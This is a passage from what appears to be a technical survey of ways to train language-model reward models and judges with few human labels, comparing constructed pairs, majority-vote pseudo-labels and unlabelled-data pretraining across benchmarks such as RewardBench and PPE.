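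Labels also become a smaller share of the total cost when they are reused, because each training run needs its own computing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained three generative models on HelpSteer3 or parts of it, which took 6,642 machine-hours in all. At the same price, that comes to $218,000, more than the crowd-worker bill for the whole dataset. Smaller reward models need less computing, so labels make up a larger share of their total cost.

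Time can limit labelling more than money does. At the pace of Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators, judging every HelpSteer3 pair four times would take 12 to 18 months. NVIDIA's suppliers used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Recruiting that many people is possible for general questions but much harder when every annotator has to be a lawyer.

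## The case for pairs whose better answer is known in advance

Annotators have to compare answers because nobody knows beforehand which one is better. Some researchers avoid this work by building each pair so that one answer should be worse. These pairs don't need annotators to label them, so a developer can get more labels by generating more pairs. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) add in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that human labels become outdated because they compare answers from older, weaker models. A developer can rebuild constructed pairs whenever a better model comes out.

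### Two ways to build a pair

If a problem has a stored answer, a language model can attempt it several times, and a program can compare each final answer with the stored one. A solution that matches is then paired, as the preferred answer, with a rejected one that doesn't. In the word problem about Tim's cable package, where the right answer is $34, a solution ending in $34 would be preferred to one ending in $42. The preferred solution may still contain faulty steps.

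For open-ended prompts, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues have a language model answer the original prompt, then write a closely related prompt that asks for something different and answer that one as well as it can. They use the second answer as the rejected answer to the original prompt.

For the user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, the model might change the request to "How do I design clear slides for a presentation?" and reply with sound advice about fonts and charts. That reply is well written but does little for someone who is panicking, so a reply that deals with the user's nerves should be better. A reward model has to compare the answer with what the user asked, because it can't spot the rejected answer by looking for clumsy writing.

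These labels are less certain than those for mathematics. If the altered prompt had been "What should I do the night before a presentation?", the reply to it might have suited the panicking user just as well.

### A judge that trains on its own critiques

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, started from WildChat, a collection of prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. They kept 20,582 prompts that called for reasoning and had Mixtral, an open language model, write both answers to each. They then trained a judge in rounds:

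1. The current judge writes 15 critiques with verdicts for each pair.
2. The researchers keep one critique at random from those that chose the better answer. If none did, they drop the pair.
3. They balance the examples so that A and B win equally often.
4. They train the original model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to imitate the critiques they kept. The result is the judge for the next round.

Mixtral wrote the critiques for the first round, and Llama judges wrote the rest. A better judge gets more pairs right, so later rounds can include pairs that were too difficult before.

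The untrained model scored 75.4% on RewardBench. The judge scored 83.9% after one round of training and 88.3% after five, or 88.7% with a vote over 32 critiques. This is a much larger gain than Mahan and colleagues got from STaR-SFT, which also trained a model to imitate its own successful critiques. However, Mahan and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, while Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used one with 70 billion and acknowledge that their method needs a capable starting model.

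They also ran the loop on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 human-labelled examples. Human labels did better at first, with 85.6% after one round, but reached only 87.0% after four. The constructed pairs finished ahead because of RewardBench's hard chat questions, where they scored 84.2% against 77.2% for the human-labelled data. On reasoning questions, the human-labelled data led by 85.1% to 81.0%. Mixing the two kinds of data for one round gave at best 85.8%, barely more than human labels alone.

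### From EvalPlanner to J1

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, combined the two constructions. They reused 17,588 of the WildChat pairs and added 4,141 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Their judge, EvalPlanner, uses only the prompt to write a plan for judging the answers, then applies the plan to both answers and gives a verdict. Training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct this way, using DPO on plans and judgements that had led to right and wrong verdicts, raised its RewardBench score from 84.0% to 93.9%.

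*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reuses EvalPlanner's data but replaces DPO with reinforcement learning. It describes the data as 22,000 pairs, about 17,000 from WildChat and 5,000 from MATH. Every example consists of a prompt, two answers and the letter of the better one, so open-ended prompts can go through the same RLVR procedure as mathematical ones.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using GRPO with the usual accuracy reward and five rollouts per input. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch.

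The J1 paper also tests a stricter consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first answer gets no reward. On PPE Correctness, this raised the share of pairs that the smaller J1 judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, and reduced the share on which its verdict changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. J1's main results come from the version without the consistency reward.

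### Judging one answer at a time

J1 also has a pointwise form, which scores a single answer from 0 to 10. No dataset contains the correct scores, so Whitehouse and colleagues train this form with pairwise labels. The model scores the two answers of a pair in separate prompts and gets a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score. If the reply to the nervous speaker gets 7.5 and the advice about slides gets 6, the reward is 1, as it would be for scores of 9 and 2.

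A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so answer order can't affect it, but it can give both answers the same score. The smaller pointwise J1 ranked 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that it beats the pairwise judge, whose best result was 43.9%, but the pairwise judge had to pick the better answer in both orders for a pair to count as correct. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge when it sees each pair in a single order.

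Averaging 32 scores breaks most ties. With that many samples, the larger pointwise J1 scored 74.8% on PPE Correctness, and the larger pairwise J1, using a vote, scored 73.7%. PPE Preference uses votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a chatbot comparison site. There, averaging raised the larger pointwise judge's score from 50.6% to 65.1%, still below the pairwise judge's 67.0%. In a poster for a later version of *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that training one model on both forms works better than either form alone.

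### J1 against judges trained on more data

DeepSeek-GRM used 237,000 examples for reinforcement learning, more than ten times as many as J1. The table gives accuracy from a single critique for the generative models.

| Model | Training pairs or examples | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | None | 56.4% | 54.7% | 69.5% |
| J1, 8B | 22,000 constructed | 60.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% |
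| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, untrained | None | 65.9% | 65.7% | 85.4% |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 22,000 constructed | 65.6% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| J1, 70B | 22,000 constructed | 66.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 237,000 | 64.7% | 59.8% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek's scalar model, 27B | 237,000 | 68.3% | 66.7% | Not given |

Whitehouse and colleagues credit the quality of their pairs for J1's lead over DeepSeek-GRM. The starting model probably matters at least as much, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE before training on any constructed pairs. Training on the pairs raised the larger J1's score by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness and 0.4 on PPE Preference.

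The comparison between J1 and EvalPlanner is better controlled, because both judges learned from the same pairs. At 70 billion parameters, J1, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 1.7 points higher than EvalPlanner, trained with DPO, on PPE overall, but half a point lower on RewardBench. At 8 billion parameters, J1 led by 5.7 points on PPE and 2.7 on RewardBench.

Small differences between versions of J1 may be due to chance. One version added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which leaves the advantages unchanged under standard GRPO, as with RM-R1's reward. Yet that version scored 2.6 points lower on RM-Bench and 6.3 points lower on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests whether an answer meets every constraint in a prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues also selected versions by their RewardBench accuracy, so J1 isn't wholly independent of that benchmark's labels, and its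 score there is probably slightly too high.

J1's smaller model now looks dated. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B without judge training. Qwen3-8B scored lower than the smaller J1 on RewardBench, at 81.6%, but higher on RM-Bench (75.8% against 73.4%) and JudgeBench (54.3% against 42.0%). The 2026 version of *J1* has a 32-billion-parameter judge built on Qwen and trained only on synthetic data, which beat OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

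### Does practice on mathematics help elsewhere?

The main results for J1 and EvalPlanner come from training on both kinds of pair, so they can't show what each kind contributed. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct for one round on separate sources and tested each judge on RewardBench.

| Training pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
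| None | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| Right and wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics | 96.1% | 58.8% | 79.4% | 83.0% | 79.3% |
| Coding prompts and altered versions | 96.6% | 55.9% | 85.3% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| Reasoning prompts and altered versions | 97.5% | 70.6% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 83.5% |
| Human-labelled pairs about harmful requests | 97.2% | 55.4% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

Training on math pairs raised the judge's accuracy on safety questions by ten points but did not improve it on hard chat questions. More surprisingly, coding pairs barely helped with reasoning questions, which include code, but raised the safety score by 16 points, almost as much as human labels on safety itself. Practice at judging probably made Llama better at using what it had already learned about dangerous requests, since pairs about arithmetic or code are unlikely to have taught it this.

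EvalPlanner provides stronger evidence of transfer. Saha and colleagues trained one version on only 2,500 mathematics prompts, and its RewardBench score rose from 84.0% to 90.5%. They don't break that gain down by category, but it can't all have come from reasoning. The overall score is the average of four categories, so the four scores together rose by about 26 points. The untrained model had already scored 97.2% on chat and 86.0% on reasoning, so perfect scores on both would have added only about 17 points. At least nine points must therefore have come from hard chat and safety questions.

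This doesn't settle whether the skill extends to tone. RewardBench's categories mostly have a defensible right answer, whereas the choice between a warm reply and a blunt one depends on what people like. Human votes test this more directly, and the results there are uneven:

- On MT-Bench, the self-taught judge's agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.
- On HelpSteer2, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.
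- On PPE Preference, J1's training added 3.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.4 at 70 billion.

Part of the reason may be that people disagree with each other, which limits any judge. But DeepSeek's scalar model scored two points higher than the larger J1 on PPE Preference, so J1 had at least some room to improve. Constructed pairs seem to help weaker judges predict people's choices much more than they help strong ones.

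Altering prompts also has a problem in principle with tone. The advice about slides is worse because it answers a different question. To get a blunt reply to the right question, a developer would have to alter the prompt to ask for bluntness and then label the result worse. The label would record the developer's own belief that people prefer warmth. That belief is probably right for some prompts, but for others the annotators were supposed to find out whether it is.

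### Are the altered answers too easy to spot?

If the rejected answer is obviously off the subject, the judge will identify it in every rollout and the pair will give GRPO no training signal. But altering the prompt works better than asking for a bad answer. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues tried asking for bad answers on the same prompts, the resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, against 83.8% with altered prompts. A model told to write badly may make cruder mistakes than those in ordinary answers.

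The large gains on hard chat questions are less convincing than they look. Many of those questions come from LLMBar, an earlier test in which the worse answer often responds to a similar but different instruction. Altered prompts produce the same kind of flaw, so a judge trained on them has been trained on the kind of error the test contains. That could explain why altered reasoning prompts raised the hard chat score by almost 12 points, although altered coding prompts lowered it by three.

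RM-Bench is a better check because its wrong answers often differ from the right ones by a small substantive error. The larger J1 scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, up from 69.5% for the untrained model. EvalPlanner scored 84.3% on the hardest RM-Bench pairs, up from 64.8% for the same untrained model. These judges can clearly find subtle flaws, but they could have learned to do so from either the mathematics pairs or the altered prompts.

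On JudgeBench's difficult pairs, the results depend more on the starting model and the training method. EvalPlanner built from Llama 3.3 improved from 48.6% to 56.6%, but the version built from Llama 3.1 improved by only 0.6 points. The larger J1 model, also built from Llama 3.3, reached 60.0%. All three models learned from the same constructed pairs, so easy pairs can't fully explain the Llama 3.1 version's small gain.

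Adding more pairs of the same sort improves the judge little. With one round of DPO, EvalPlanner scored 92.3% on RewardBench with 5,000 pairs and 92.5% with 22,000. It reached 93.9% when Saha and colleagues held back 17,000 pairs for a second round and used the improved judge to generate new critiques. The new critiques seem to have mattered more than the number of pairs.

The filter in these methods also tends to remove the most difficult pairs. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues drop a pair when all 15 verdicts go against its label, and Saha and colleagues drop it when none of their sampled judgements matches the label. This removes many pairs whose altered answer is the better one, but also sound pairs that the judge can't yet judge correctly. Without an annotator, the researchers can't tell the two kinds apart.

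Some of J1's developers have since changed how they obtain answers. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a judge on answers sampled from the policy it would later help to train, because they found that judges trained on other models' answers gave that policy less accurate rewards. For mathematics problems whose final answers a simple program can't check, they sampled 16 solutions per problem from a small Qwen model and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, mark each one correct or incorrect. The judge therefore learns from the policy's own mistakes, but its labels are only as reliable as the larger model's marking.

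## The case for training on the model's own verdicts

Developers need a stored solution or an altered prompt to build a pair in which one answer is known to be better. They have many more pairs of answers to the same prompt that nobody has compared, and some researchers think a reward model can learn from these without labels. These researchers have the model judge each pair several times and treat its most common verdict as correct. Producing this pseudo-label takes almost no extra computation, because GRPO already samples a group of verdicts for every pair.

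It isn't obvious why training on a model's own verdicts should work, because the pseudo-label only repeats what the model already tends to write. The best evidence that it can work comes from mathematics.

### Majority voting in TTRL

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the questions from mathematics tests without using the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The policy writes 64 solutions to each question, a program extracts the final answers, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLVR, with GRPO updating the policy on 32 of the 64 solutions.

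Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to its score when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the same questions with the true answers. After training, a single answer from the model was right more often than a majority vote of 64 answers had been before. Some of this gain may be specific to Qwen models, which can improve at mathematics even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. But Llama-3.1-8B improved too, from 48.6% to 63.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, most gains were small and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse.

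Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. In the problem about Tim's cable package, the right answer is $34. Suppose eight solutions give $42 twice, $34 once, and five other amounts once each. $42 wins the vote, so the two $42 solutions wrongly earn a reward of 1 and the $34 solution wrongly earns 0. The other five correctly earn 0. On AIME 2024, a competition with much harder problems, the voted label was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training. Yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the wrong answers were scattered.

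Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a second explanation. Every question in a batch updates the same weights, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction, and in mathematics they mostly don't. In one training batch, 76 questions had the wrong voted label, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the batch's update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

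They also deliberately flipped 20% of the true labels. Flipping them at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but flipping them according to solution length cut the update's cosine similarity with the correct update to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

### Voting on verdicts

Majority voting needs answers that a program can match exactly, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out. Kind replies to the user panicking about a presentation will rarely have the same wording, so majority voting can't choose among a policy's replies. A reward model's verdict is always A or B, so majority voting can be applied to its verdicts on any pair, including pairs that differ only in tone.

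But with only two possible verdicts, a wrong label reverses every reward, whether it comes from a vote or a human. Suppose seven of eight rollouts choose the blunt reply when the warm one is better. A correct human label would give the one critique that chose the warm reply an advantage of +2.65, but the majority vote gives it −2.65.

Sampling more rollouts doesn't necessarily make the majority vote more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by sampling too few rollouts from bias in the model's majority. If each rollout has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority vote over nine rollouts is right 73% of the time, and one over 65 rollouts is right about 95% of the time. If the chance is 40%, a majority vote over 65 rollouts is right only about 5% of the time. Training on the majority's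 verdicts then makes the wrong verdict even more common, a loop that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for mathematics.

Errors in judgement may also cancel out less than arithmetic errors do. Prompted judges often favour longer answers, and this bias pushes the weights in the same direction on every pair it affects, much as the length rule did in Wilson and colleagues' test. They measured updates only on mathematics problems, so it's unclear how well their result applies to preferences.

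A developer can avoid the problem of two verdicts by taking a majority vote among the answers to a question before pairing them. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) does this to build pairs for training a judge that evaluates answers about images. The judge then trains on those of its own critiques in which it chose the majority answer. This works only for questions with short answers that a program can compare.

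### How ConsistRM makes its labels

Liang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, designed ConsistRM to make voted verdicts more reliable. They trained Qwen3 models on pairs from HelpSteer3 and ignored the human labels when calculating rewards. A verdict for the first answer counts as −1 and a verdict for the second as +1. Training on a pair then works as follows:

1. The model writes eight critiques with verdicts, and a program averages the verdicts. If the warm reply comes first and wins by six votes to two, the average is −0.5.
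2. The program averages the pseudo-labels that the same pair received earlier in training.
3. It adds the two averages, and the sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label. With past labels averaging −1, the sum is −1.5 and the label favours the warm reply.
4. Each verdict earns +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is exactly zero, the pair has no label and every valid rollout earns 0.
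5. An embedding model converts the critiques to vectors and ranks them by how closely they resemble the others in the group. The highest-ranked critiques earn an extra 0.1 if their verdicts match the pseudo-label.

A rollout in the wrong format gets −5 instead.

The rule in step 3 abstains much less often than Liang and colleagues' description of it suggests. In their example, the current votes average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5. The two averages favor different answers, but their sum is 0.3, so the pair still gets a label.

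Past labels also carry a lot of weight. If they all favour the warm reply, their average is −1, and even eight votes for the blunt reply can only bring the sum to zero. Training goes through the data only four times, so few pairs have a chance to change labels. This protects good labels from a bad round of votes, but it makes bad labels just as hard to correct.

GRPO can magnify the small bonus for similar critiques. When all eight verdicts match the pseudo-label, the main reward is the same for every rollout and cancels out. If four of the critiques earn the extra 0.1, the usual formula gives those four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. From such a pair, the model learns only to write critiques that resemble its other critiques.

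Liang and colleagues assume that similar critiques are more reliable, and one experiment supports this. When they rewarded the half of the critiques least similar to the others, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on RewardBench and JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 65.8%. Rewarding critiques that the model wrote with high confidence lowered the average by about as much.

### ConsistRM against human labels

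The main comparison averages accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and PPE Preference. The labelled baselines used HelpSteer3's human labels.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human labels | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on majority votes | 69.5% | 71.7% |
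| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

ConsistRM beat reinforcement learning on human labels by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger. However, the comparison is uneven because ConsistRM had a critique bonus and the labelled baseline did not, though Liang and colleagues could have added one. Without the bonus, ConsistRM was half a point ahead of human labels on the smaller model and 0.3 points behind on the larger. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the pseudo-labels seem to have worked about as well as HelpSteer3's human labels.

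The lead also depends heavily on one benchmark for each model. The smaller ConsistRM scored 56.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 51.1% for the version trained on human labels, and the two were within half a point on every other benchmark. JudgeBench counted a pair as correct only if the model chose correctly in both orders, so a more consistent model gains most there. The larger ConsistRM made its biggest gain on PPE Preference, where it scored 67.7% against 65.4%. This gain is more encouraging for the method because PPE Preference records people's votes.

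Plain majority voting was less reliable. It lowered the smaller model's score on PPE Preference from 63.3% to 61.8% and the larger model's score on RMB from 78.8% to 74.2%. Liang and colleagues attribute the drops to growing bias in the pseudo-labels late in training.

ConsistRM tests its components by removing them one at a time from the larger model. Without the past labels, the average fell to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. That version combines majority voting with the critique bonus, and it did worse than majority voting alone, which averaged 71.7%. So the bonus seems to help only when the labels are stable, and it might not have added 1.3 points to the human-labelled baseline.

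Without the current votes, the average was 72.3%. In that version, the formula as written keeps each pair's first label throughout training. Surprisingly, fixed labels from an early version of the model did almost as well as human labels. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the correct update. Stable labels may matter more for verdicts than for mathematics, since changing a verdict's label reverses every reward in the group.

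ConsistRM did use human labels to filter its training data. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair that the model judged correctly in all eight rollouts, which left 12,098 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Using labels for this probably gave it little advantage, because unanimous groups provide no accuracy signal and a developer without labels could drop all of them, right or wrong. Still, nobody has shown that the method works as well without the filter.

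The reported accuracy of the pseudo-labels is harder to accept. It starts at 80% and reaches 91.5% after 320 training steps. The filter had already removed about two-thirds of the pairs in HelpSteer3, and the model had judged all of the removed pairs correctly. If the 80% refers to the remaining pairs, the untrained model must have agreed with the annotators on about 93% of the dataset, yet the untrained models scored only about 64% on PPE Preference. The accuracy figures may come from an easier sample.

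Liang and colleagues also retrained the model without the pairs whose voted pseudo-labels contradicted the human labels. Removing these pairs did not improve the average, which went from 73.5% to 73.3%.

### GRAM-R² and critiques for unlabelled pairs

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) starts with labelled pairs and adds unlabelled ones. Its reward model learns by supervised fine-tuning, so every pair needs a written critique as well as a verdict. A second model, called the preference-proving model, supplies the critiques.

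The preference-proving model reads a pair with its label and writes reasons for that label. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained it on about 40,500 HelpSteer3 pairs for which annotators had explained their choices. It writes four candidate critiques for each new pair, and they keep the one with the highest score on

score = −log P(critique | pair, label) / log P(critique).

This favours reasons specific to the pair over reasons that would fit almost any pair. Suppose a critique says that the warm reply acknowledges the user's panic. If its log-probability is −60 with the pair in view and −120 without it, its score is −0.5. A stock remark that one reply is clearer and more helpful might have log-probabilities of −20 and −25, for a score of −0.8, so the specific critique scores higher.

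The preference-proving model first wrote critiques for a million labelled pairs from open datasets, and the reward model was trained on these. Three rounds of self-training followed, each with 750,000 unlabelled pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In each round, the reward model judged every pair several times and took a majority vote. Wang, Mu and colleagues discarded pairs that were too long or had malformed verdicts, then kept the 500,000 whose labels the model was most confident in. The preference-proving model wrote critiques for those, and the reward model was trained again on all the data collected so far. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 pairs per round gave worse results. The last step was fine-tuning the reward model on HelpSteer3 with the annotators' reasons.

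GRAM-R² therefore trained on 1.5 million pseudo-labelled pairs and just over a million labelled ones. The table compares it with two other reward models trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same million labelled pairs.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Generative, no critique | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Some of the JudgeBench results are odd. The plain scalar model scored 88.2% on the knowledge questions, while DeepSeek-R1 and the 2024 Skywork scalar model built from Llama-3.1-8B both scored 59.1%, possibly because the million training pairs closely resemble those questions. All three models in the table would share this advantage, but it would make comparisons with outside models such as RM-R1 unreliable.

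Most of GRAM-R²'s lead comes from the critiques. A version trained on the pseudo-labels without critiques scored 80.4% on RM-Bench, only 1.2 points above the generative baseline, which used no unlabelled data. A version with critiques but without the million labelled pairs scored 82.6%. So unlabelled pairs can replace most of the ordinary labels if a model can write good critiques for those pairs.

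Those reasons depend on human annotators. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 labelled pairs, critiques from the preference-proving model, which had learned from the annotators' explanations, gave 74.3% on RM-Bench. Critiques that GPT-4o wrote from a prompt, without that training, gave 64.7%.

The extra training also meant that a new task needed fewer labels. After fine-tuning on 1,000 science and engineering pairs from HelpSteer3, GRAM-R² was 17.1 points more accurate than a generative reward model trained on those pairs alone. Some of that advantage must come from the preference-proving model, which had already learned from all of HelpSteer3's explanations.

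Wang, Mu and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against a standard set of answers. The policy trained with GRAM-R² had a length-adjusted win rate of 13.8%, compared with 10.2% for the policy trained with the generative baseline and 7.4% for the one trained with the scalar model.

### One model as policy and judge

In TTRL the policy supplies its own rewards, so developers need no separate reward model. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics questions, once with labels chosen by majority vote among the model's own answers and once with true labels. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with voted labels and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers had risen by only 2.6 points with voted labels,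 compared with 9.9 with true labels.

Training on voted labels mainly made the model give its usual answer more reliably, but it also corrected some of those answers. Of 66 difficult problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after training, although none of those problems had been in the training batches.

*CoVerRL* (2026) has the same model check its votes. The model first solves a question many times, and the most frequent answer becomes a draft label. It then verifies the solutions that reached that answer. The question stays in the training set only if most of the checks are favourable, which should remove questions on which the model keeps making the same mistake. But because the same weights write both the solutions and the checks, the checks may miss mistakes that are common in the solutions.

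## The case for learning preferences from other data

A reward model that trains on its own judgments has no outside information to correct its consistent mistakes. People have already produced plenty of such information for other purposes. Web pages show how sound arguments continue, captions describe pictures, and public preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of choices between pieces of text. Some researchers think a reward model can learn most of what it needs from this material, so developers would need to collect few or no labels for their own task.

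Unlabelled text and captions could remove the need for annotators. Reusing labels from another task saves money only if someone has already paid for them.

### Practice at writing both answers

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, train a generative reward model in two stages. Before it sees any labels, the model reads a prompt and learns to write both answers of a pair, one after the other, by minimizing

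loss = −log π(answer 1, answer 2 | prompt).

For the user panicking about a presentation, the model would practise writing the warm reply and then the blunt one, or the other way round, with neither counted as better. Wang, Gan and colleagues expect that once a model has learned how answers to the same prompt can differ, it will need fewer labels to learn which one people prefer.

The labels come in afterwards, when the model learns to predict "A" or "B" without writing a critique. This stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. If *z* is the gap between the model's raw scores for the labelled letter and the other letter, the loss is

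−log σ(*z*) + 0.1*z*.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The sum is smallest when σ(*z*) is 0.9, so training stops raising the model's probability for the labelled answer once it reaches 90%. This limits how confident a wrong label can make the model.

Wang, Gan and colleagues trained GRAM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400,000 pairs of answers from Unified-Feedback, a public collection. In the first stage, they trained the model to write answers without using the preference labels. GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for a generative model trained on the labels alone. Adding label smoothing to that model raised its score only to 80.7%, so most of the gain depends on the first stage.

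After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM was 75.6% accurate, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 available pairs. This 97% reduction in labelled pairs excludes the Unified-Feedback labels that GRAM had already learned from. Unified-Feedback seems to include summaries, since the researchers had to filter them out for another experiment.

The other experiment gives a cleaner measure because every model trained on the same number of labelled summary pairs (5,000). The pre-trained models had first trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs.

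| Unlabelled pairs used for practice | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, without summaries | 67.4% |
| General, with some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Even unrelated pairs added 11 points, and pairs from the target task added 18. A developer with few labels would therefore do well to collect unlabelled answers to prompts like those in the target task. A language model can write these answers.

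Training a model to write answers seems to help it less with spotting small errors. A model can learn what a typical solution looks like without learning to find a single wrong step. When Wang, Mu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter GRAM on RM-Bench for their work on GRAM-R², it scored 69.9% overall and 55.2% on mathematics, which is not far above chance.

### Reference policies and web pages

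*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, which learns to distinguish the outputs of different policies and to measure how much they differ. This difference determines the reward. A developer supplies a reference answer showing the desired behaviour, and an answer earns a higher reward the more it looks like the work of the same policy. POLAR's developers report that it was more accurate than larger reward models and improved along a power law as they scaled it up.

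Someone still has to choose POLAR's reference, and that choice determines whether POLAR favours a warm or a blunt reply to the nervous speaker. Wang, Mu and colleagues left POLAR out of their comparison because RM-Bench and JudgeBench supply no reference answers. They also say that POLAR, like GRAM, needs some labelled fine-tuning after pre-training.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a scalar reward model without preference labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut each passage of mathematical web text in two and treat the opening as a prompt. The passage's real continuation is the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the training batch are the rejected ones.

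Suppose a web page contains a solution to the problem about Tim's cable package, and the text is cut after "the two services come to $20, or". The real continuation begins "$16 after the discount". The model is trained to score it above the second halves of all the other passages in the batch, using the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over these comparisons. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons at no labelling cost. Fan and colleagues also penalize large scores, because web text is a noisy guide to quality and the model could otherwise become overconfident.

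The training data contained 11 million tokens, or roughly eight million words. A model built from Llama-3.2-3B gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, with gains of 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. The baseline was the same model with an untrained scoring layer, which started close to chance, and the trained model still scored only 36.2%. The best model, built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 57.0%, far below the 84.1% of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The reported gains are also peaks reached during training, which a developer can't find without a labelled test.

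The gain depended heavily on where the researchers cut the text. It was 7.7 points when they allowed cuts in mid-sentence, but only 0.8 when they cut only between sentences. Fan and colleagues explain that their method for preserving sentences threw away many passages, so each batch mixed unrelated documents. With mid-sentence cuts, many passages in a batch came from the same document, and the model had to do more than recognise the topic.

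| Method | Kind of reward model | Better answer before any labels | Preference labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Generative, no critique | Neither, as the model learns to write both | Yes, for fine-tuning |
| POLAR | Scalar | The one closer to a reference policy's output | Yes, for fine-tuning |
| Web continuations | Scalar | The real continuation of the passage | None |

Only the web method, of the three, uses unlabelled data to learn that one particular answer is better than another. It learns to prefer the answer that fits the preceding text, which doesn't separate the warm reply from the blunt one because both fit the user's request. The improvement on safety is harder to explain, since pages about mathematics contain little about refusing dangerous requests. The training probably made the model better at using what it had already learned, as with the coding pairs that raised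 a judge's safety score.

### Captions with one fact changed

In October 2026, five of the same researchers applied the idea to images in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with 70,000 web captions and uses a program to corrupt copies of them. For example, it changes "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Only the first matches the picture, so nobody has to label the pair. Other edits reorder the caption's clauses or replace its ending with that of a different caption, and 15% of the rejected captions come from another image. The program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

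The reward model is very small. Li and colleagues run the image, the prompt and the caption through a frozen Qwen3-VL model, which reads both images and text. They average its internal representations of the caption's tokens at one intermediate layer and call the result *h*. The score is

*s* = *w* · *h*,

a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. Training changes only the weights *w*, of which the 2-billion-parameter version has 2,048. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss and about a thousandth of the computing needed to fine-tune the whole model.

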